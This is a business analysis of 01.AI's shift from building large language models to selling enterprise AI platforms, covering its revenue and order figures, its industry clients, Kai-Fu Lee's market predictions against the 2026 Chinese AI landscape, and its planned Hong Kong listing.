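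Speed matters a great deal once a company runs its own servers. If a server costs 1,000 yuan a day and answers 10,000 questions, each answer costs 0.1 yuan, and software that doubles the number of answers halves the cost of each. 01.AI had experience making inference faster from its work on Yi-Lightning, but most of its infrastructure team had gone to Alibaba Cloud, which was now both an investor in 01.AI and a competitor. Alibaba Cloud's guide also recommends SGLang, a free program for fast inference that anyone can install. 01.AI may well have been better at this work than a company that only resold servers, but it is much less clear what advantage it had over Alibaba.

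01.AI could still compete by knowing particular industries well. Lee told 36Kr that he would use his own contacts to enter a few industries and look there for problems that a standard product could solve, rather than hire 300 salespeople, as some AI companies could.

### Gaming, finance, law and energy

In March 2025, 01.AI planned to adapt DeepSeek's models for clients in finance, gaming and law, according to The Decoder. Gaming was the furthest along. In January, Lee had said that the gaming business was growing significantly and that 01.AI had recently made it a separate company after running it for several months. He planned to do the same with finance and other applications. He would judge each unit by whether outside investors put money in, because he thought one that nobody wanted to fund could not support itself. KrASIA's translation names no gaming customer and does not say how large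 a stake 01.AI kept, so it is unclear whether 01.AI's later revenue includes the gaming company's.

Finance is the industry with the most named partners and clients. On 7 March, Baiwang (2025) announced an agreement with 01.AI to develop a model that would help financial institutions control risk and plan their marketing. Baiwang, which says it handles tax and transaction data for more than 28 million companies, was to contribute data and industry knowledge. It said that its own risk-control agent was already useful to large clients, but it reported no results for the joint model, which the two companies had yet to build. In October, Pandaily's *01.AI Ushers in a New Leadership Era* (2025) named the insurer AIA as a client but did not say what 01.AI did for it.

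Results should be easier to measure in finance than in other fields. Lee told Chan that finance was the best field for generative AI because it is "just numbers" and investors can measure their returns. He also mentioned compliance, fraud and money laundering as suitable areas. DigFin reported similar remarks from an HSBC conference in Hong Kong, where Lee said 01.AI was developing applications on DeepSeek for finance and other fields. A bank could count how many fraudulent payments a system caught and how many legitimate ones it blocked, but 01.AI's announcements for finance contain no such figures.

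Law is on the list of industries, but there is little evidence that 01.AI pursued it. The Decoder names no legal product or client, and neither Pandaily's October coverage nor the HKTDC listing includes law among 01.AI's industries.

In 2024 Lee told 36Kr of "notable results" in energy, an older line of business for 01.AI, but he named no customer and gave no numbers. He was less enthusiastic in the Financial Times interview, where he listed energy and mining companies, banks and insurers among the traditional businesses that were unprepared for AI. Some had not yet digitised their operations. In the English version of the interview, 01.AI turns such companies away because the work would take too long and cost too much. In the Chinese version, which is more polite, 01.AI advises them to lay the groundwork first.

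Lee also complained that some clients asked for a customer service agent, which he no longer considered one of the best uses of the technology. In March 2025, he had given customer service as one of three examples of what WanZhi would do for DeepSeek.

### WanZhi 2.0 and the "Super Employees"

The second version of WanZhi, which 01.AI released later in 2025, centred on agents. *Company Overview* describes them as capable of "deep thinking and task planning", meaning that the model divides a job into steps and works through them. 01.AI sold them as "Super Employees". Gasgoo's *01.AI, AgiBot Reach Strategic Partnership* mentions one called Super Employee Wanzai and names government and finance as sectors that 01.AI served. Pandaily reported that by October 01.AI offered more than 30 types, for government, finance and industry. That figure doesn't show how many companies used them or how much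 work they did.

Besides AIA, Pandaily names the recruitment company Zhaopin as a client, again without details. The only government partner it names is Kazakhstan, with which 01.AI developed AlemLLM, a Kazakh-language model. Pandaily reports no measured results for any of the three.

Baidu's cloud division had launched its own "digital employees" on 5 August for jobs in marketing, finance and car sales, according to Pandaily's *Baidu AI Cloud Launches the World's First Batch of AI Digital Employees* (2025).

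### Revenue projections for 2025

In March 2025, Lee projected first-quarter revenue of RMB 100 million (about $14 million), as much as in all of 2024. The Decoder noted that 01.AI was not yet profitable. Zhang reported that domestic business revenue alone had nearly reached the previous year's total "in the first quarter of 2024", evidently an error for 2025.

Four quarters at that rate would have brought in RMB 400 million. Audited revenue for 2025 was RMB 250 million, according to Huxiu's *李开复为零一万物讲新故事* (2026). That was about two and a half times the 2024 figure, a good result for a company that had just changed its business. But if Lee's first-quarter projection was right, the other three quarters averaged only RMB 50 million each. The first quarter may have fallen short, or it may have included a few large contracts. Lee may also have been counting signed orders, which totaled RMB 500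 million for the year. An order becomes revenue only as 01.AI delivers the work, which can take many months for custom projects.

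## The prediction and the company in 2026

Lee guessed in March 2025 that the Chinese market would have three winners. In late 2026, four startups he had left out were still training large models, and some had raised billions of dollars. 01.AI was building on DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and GLM, a model from Z.ai, one of those four startups.

### Chinese model developers in late 2026

The Chinese press used to group 01.AI with five other startups as the "six little tigers" of large models. 潮新闻's *李开复的AI新战场，为何是杭州？* (2026) reports that Z.ai and MiniMax went public, Moonshot and StepFun stayed with foundation models, Baichuan moved into medicine, and 01.AI stopped competing on models. StepFun was also preparing to list, according to 信報's *IPO丨AI六小虎零一萬物謀明年香港上市*.

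In July 2026, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, which has about 3 trillion parameters, more than four times as many as DeepSeek-R1. Moonshot had previously relied more on distillation and reinforcement learning, but it built K3 mainly by scaling up pre-training, according to Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026). Z.ai instead kept the same base model and spent its extra computing power on later stages of training. Moonshot's valuation had reached $50 billion by October, and the company hoped to list in Hong Kong in early 2027, according to Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* (2026).

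The large technology groups were spending heavily too. Tencent and Alibaba together put about RMB 120 billion into AI equipment and buildings in one quarter, and ByteDance was considering models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters. Tencent also co-led DeepSeek's autumn funding round with the battery maker CATL. Companies from other industries were developing language models from scratch. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* covers such efforts by the phone maker Xiaomi, the delivery company Meituan and the games company miHoYo.

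The table gives Epoch AI's revenue estimates for six developers, as 张 summarised them in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*. Annualised revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12. For ByteDance and Alibaba, the estimates mostly cover sales of model access, so they leave out much of the revenue the two groups get from AI.

| Developer | Annualised revenue, September 2026 | Main sources of money |
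|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | $4 billion | Its other businesses |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion | Its other businesses and a planned HK$80 billion share sale |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion | Hong Kong listing; planned Shanghai listing to raise RMB 15 billion |
| Moonshot | About $1 billion | Private investors, about $7.5 billion in 2026 by August |
| DeepSeek | About $1 billion | Its founder and two private rounds in 2026 |
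| MiniMax | $0.8 billion | Hong Kong listing; second listing planned |

The research firm Rhodium Group estimates DeepSeek's revenue at only $500 million, according to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026). DeepSeek was preparing its own Shanghai listing.

### How the prediction has held up

Lee was right to expect dozens of companies to keep training and releasing models. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes a "rotating cast of dozens". The headlines that only three companies would survive were wrong, but they had overstated what Lee said.

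Lee's claim that a company needed hundreds of millions of users to justify the cost has a mixed record. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao had about 380 million monthly users, Alibaba's Tongyi 170 million and DeepSeek 130 million, so only Doubao clearly met that threshold. Having many users also did little for profits. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax's consumer apps averaged 27.6 million monthly users, of whom about 6% paid. The apps' gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, was 4.7%, compared with 69.4% in MiniMax's much smaller business of serving developers and companies.

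Lee's argument that free models hold down prices has held up better. On 26 August 2026, Z.ai published the weights of GLM 5.3 Flash and put the model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. Within a day, 12 other companies were selling the same model there. By 15 September there were 26, eight of them cheaper than Z.ai. Total use of the model grew by 17%, but Z.ai's share of it fell from 88% to 22%. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek, too, receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models. Moonshot tried to avoid this problem with K3's licence, which requires large companies that sell access to the model to sign a commercial agreement.

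Investors made up the difference. Z.ai's gross margin on model access was 24.6% in the first half of 2026. If all of its $1.8 billion in revenue earned that margin, it would have about $440 million a year for research, salaries and everything else. The Shanghai listing would bring in about five times as much. In July 2026 Lee still said that "only a handful of companies with essentially bottomless balance sheets" could justify building models from scratch, according to The Next Web's *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure*. Z.ai and Moonshot don't have such balance sheets, but they have found the money so far.

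The three companies Lee predicted would win had about two thirds of the revenue in the table. But Z.ai came third, ahead of DeepSeek, the company Lee thought had the most momentum. ByteDance, his most speculative choice, was first in both revenue and users.

Lee can fairly reply that he was talking about profit, which neither a listing nor a funding round demonstrates. DeepSeek's reported valuation of $74 billion is about 150 times Rhodium's estimate of its annualised revenue, compared with multiples of 34 for OpenAI and 21 for Anthropic. Lee told Securities Times in September 2026 that AI investment was somewhat overheated and that nobody knew how valuations would hold up when growth slowed. If investors stop providing money, the market may still shrink to three companies. But he never gave a date, so this defence could last indefinitely. The narrower idea that startups outside his three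 could not raise enough money to compete has so far proved wrong.

Of the four American companies Lee named, OpenAI had annualised revenue of about $40 billion and Anthropic about $65 billion, while Google can fund its models from its other businesses. xAI's position is more doubtful. Lee called it the fastest-moving of the four in *彭博社对话李开复*, but it merged with SpaceX in February 2026, and Gul counts only three American "frontier champions".

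### Boss AI and the ontology

01.AI moved further away from models. In September 2026, its public platform stopped offering model trials and API access, which lets other companies' software call a model, according to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment* (2026). The company now fine-tunes DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM for business customers and usually installs them on the customer's own machines. Its main product is Boss AI, an assistant for chief executives. It sells similar products for investment and sales managers, all built on a platform called Wance in Chinese and TrueNorth in English.

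Lee gave his reasons in Huxiu's *对话李开复* (2026). Many people had enjoyed DeepSeek on their phones, he said, but it often went unused once a company installed it. He compared the model to a brilliant new graduate who doesn't know who reports to whom at the company, how work gets done, who makes which decisions or where the data are. In 2025 Lee had blamed a lack of middleware, which WanZhi was supposed to supply. By 2026 he thought a company also needed an ontology.

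In business software, an ontology defines things such as a company's customers, orders, parts and employees, records how they are connected, and sets out what people or programs may do with them. Lee told Huxiu that an ontology is the core of what Palantir offers. Palantir is an American company that combines data for governments and businesses and helps them act on it.

Suppose the head of a pump manufacturer asks which customers will suffer if a supplier delivers its bearings three weeks late. A document search might find the supplier's contract, but no document contains the answer. With an ontology, the system can follow the links from the supplier to the bearing, from the bearing to two pump models, and from those models to the open orders. It subtracts the bearings in stock and finds that 14 orders from five customers will be late. The ontology also records that the purchasing manager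 may spend up to RMB 500,000 with another supplier, so the system can draft an order and send it to that manager.

Making the links is the hard part. The same bearing may be listed as "BRG-204" in the purchasing database and "front bearing" in the production plan, and a model will miss some of the orders if the two names aren't linked. Engineers have to find these links inside the company and update them when something changes. Palantir calls them forward-deployed engineers, and 01.AI has adopted the name and the practice.

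Huxiu's *李开复为零一万物讲新故事* describes Palantir's work for Airbus. To build more A350 aircraft, Airbus had to coordinate hundreds of teams in four countries and some 5 million parts. Palantir brought the production plans, shifts, deliveries and defects together on one platform, and deliveries sped up by 33%. 01.AI has published nothing comparable about a customer. Its best-known figures are about its own sales. It said that its orders grew fivefold and that it converted twice as many sales leads after it began using the system. Lee was courting chief executives around the world at the same time, so the improvement can't be entirely due to the software.

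Boss AI's information comes partly from employees. Lee described an internal version, "Kai-Fu AI", that reads meetings, identifies key staff and warns when someone may be about to leave. A wrong warning could harm an employee's career. According to IT之家, Lee has said that AI cannot bear responsibility and that people must make the final decision.

### From small agents to large contracts

Lee turned away from single-purpose agents because he thought they made little money and changed little for the companies that bought them. Chinese companies usually bought them through tenders that went to the lowest bidder, for several hundred thousand yuan or perhaps a million, and he didn't want contracts that lost money every time. An agent for customer service or legal work might replace a few assistants or ten call-centre staff, but it didn't change the buyer's competitive position.

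Lee now looks for contracts worth tens of millions of yuan that cover strategy, software and organisational change. Only a client's chief executive can approve such a contract. In a conversation with AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, which Sina reported in June 2026, Lee said that IT departments, whose job is to keep systems running, prefer safe uses of little value, such as meeting notes and internal search. He expected that most AI programmes led by IT departments would fail.

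This also suits 01.AI commercially, because a chief executive who bypasses the IT department leaves out the people best able to test the product and compare it with cheaper ones. But 01.AI offers to share some of the risk. In an interview carried by NetEase, Lee said that the initial consulting fee only covers costs and that 01.AI's main earnings depend on how much the client's business improves. This appeals to customers, but the two sides have to agree on how much of any improvement came from AI. Lee thought perhaps one company in a hundred was ready for such a project.

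Lee met more than a hundred chief executives and government leaders in a year, about half of them outside China, and said that 10% to 15% of approaches ended in a contract. At that rate, a hundred meetings would produce 10 to 15 customers. If these were the only customers, the RMB 1.5 billion in orders that 01.AI gives for 2026 would average RMB 100 million to 150 million per customer, well above the contract size Lee described. Either the sales staff won many customers without him or a few very large contracts make up much of the total.

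### Government and overseas projects

Local governments probably account for some of the largest contracts. When asked why orders had grown so much, Lee named projects in Wuhan and in Neijiang, a city in Sichuan. 01.AI supplies an agent platform that runs on local machines and then helps promote it to state-owned and private companies in the area.

Lee sits on Kazakhstan's national council for AI development. Besides the Kazakh-language model AlemLLM, 01.AI is helping to build a national platform for AI education, according to 智东西. Lee calls this "sovereign AI" and says governments fear losing control if foreigners own their models, data and applications. He applies the same idea to companies, which he says should be free to switch models and suppliers. Open models make it easier to replace DeepSeek with Qwen, but 01.AI would be harder to replace once its engineers had built the map that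 the whole system depends on.

01.AI also set up a joint venture with CP Group, a Thai conglomerate with a large farming business. The venture, 万蜂智能, uses AI to improve results at chicken and egg farms. Chicken deaths and eggs per hen are easy to count, so the project could provide unusually clear evidence, but Lee gave no results.

In early 2025, Lee said that 01.AI did no business with companies abroad. By July 2026, about half of its business came from outside China, in Asia, Europe and South America. The Next Web reports that Lee ruled out the United States because buyers there distrust Chinese software.

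### The comparison with Palantir

Lee calls 01.AI "the Palantir of China". Palantir doesn't train frontier models either, and it increasingly competes with OpenAI and Anthropic to be the platform on which companies and governments use AI, according to Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs* (2026). But Palantir has spent more than 20 years on its software, while 01.AI had about 240 employees in July 2026 and still relied on Lee as its chief salesman. Huxiu's profile warns that customers may be buying their trust in him, which is hard to pass on to other staff.

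Z.ai's experience is directly relevant to 01.AI's plan because it suggests that a company can make a profit on each customer by installing models on customers' own machines and still find the business hard to expand. In 2025, this work brought in 73.7% of Z.ai's revenue at a gross margin of about 48.8%, compared with 18.9% for model access. Yet Z.ai cut it to 13.5% of revenue in the first half of 2026 because delivery and maintenance costs did not fall enough as the business grew.

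An earlier generation of Chinese AI companies ran into similar trouble with custom projects. SenseTime, which sells image recognition, lost RMB 4.3 billion on revenue of RMB 3.8 billion in 2024. A year later, customers owed it more than RMB 3.3 billion in bills that were over three years old.

Lee answers that AI has made custom work much cheaper. He says a team can now turn a demonstration into a usable product in one day to two months. If so, 01.AI could serve more customers without hiring at the same rate. But besides writing code, its engineers still have to learn how each company works.

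### Orders, revenue and profit

01.AI's orders for 2025 were worth twice its revenue of RMB 250 million. A company records revenue as it delivers the work, and the cash may come later still. If a customer signed a two-year contract for RMB 60 million in November, orders would rise by the full amount at once. If 01.AI then completed RMB 5 million of the work by the end of December at a cost of RMB 6 million, the contract would add RMB 5 million to that year's revenue and lose RMB 1 million. Fees that depend on results make revenue even harder to predict from orders.

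The figure for 2026 is less certain. Huxiu writes in the introduction to its June interview that contracts for the year had already reached RMB 1.5 billion, but then asks Lee about an order target of the same amount. KrASIA's *01.AI targets 2027 IPO* reported more than RMB 1.5 billion in orders as of May. Huxiu's July profile repeats this and gives a full-year target of RMB 1.5 billion to 2 billion, but 每经网 still called RMB 1.5 billion a target at the end of October. If 01.AI had signed that much by May, it had already met the lower end of its target. The May total may include preliminary agreements or contracts from earlier years, but none of these reports explains how 01.AI counted its orders.

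Delivering so much work would also be difficult. RMB 1.5 billion is more than RMB 6 million for each of 240 employees, about six times the 2025 revenue per person at the same headcount. Hardware and subcontractors could account for part of the total, but they would also reduce the profit. 01.AI said in May that it aimed to become profitable in 2026.

### Hangzhou's investment and the planned listing

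On 28 October 2026, 01.AI signed an agreement with the city of Hangzhou and its Linping district. State investors from the city and district agreed to invest several hundred million yuan, and 01.AI agreed to move its headquarters there from Beijing. Hangzhou is also home to DeepSeek and Alibaba. Lee told 潮新闻 that Hangzhou was the only city to prepare a complete plan within a month, and that a company about to go public needs a city that understands and supports it.

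Linping has many manufacturers that might become customers. It gives companies vouchers worth up to RMB 2 million a year for computing power, and it subsidises companies that try out new technology and those that supply it, according to 杭州网. 01.AI and the district may also set up a joint investment fund. All this should help 01.AI win business in Linping, but a subsidised order is weaker evidence of demand than one a factory pays for in full.

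杭州网 calls the new headquarters a landmark project for general-purpose large models, alongside DeepSeek and Qwen. That description fits 01.AI in 2023 better than it fits the company at the time of the move.

01.AI plans to list in Hong Kong in 2027. It is unwinding its offshore holding structure, which it must do before the listing, and raising another private round first. Lee expects that round to close around the time 01.AI publishes its first annual results. 信報 reports that the proceeds of the listing would go to research and infrastructure. Lee is also betting that investors will come to value applications more highly. He told 潮新闻 that Silicon Valley's AI application companies will probably be worth more in total than its model developers within three years. The application companies have a long way to go, since Rhodium's figures imply that OpenAI and Anthropic alone were worth about $2.7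 trillion in September 2026.
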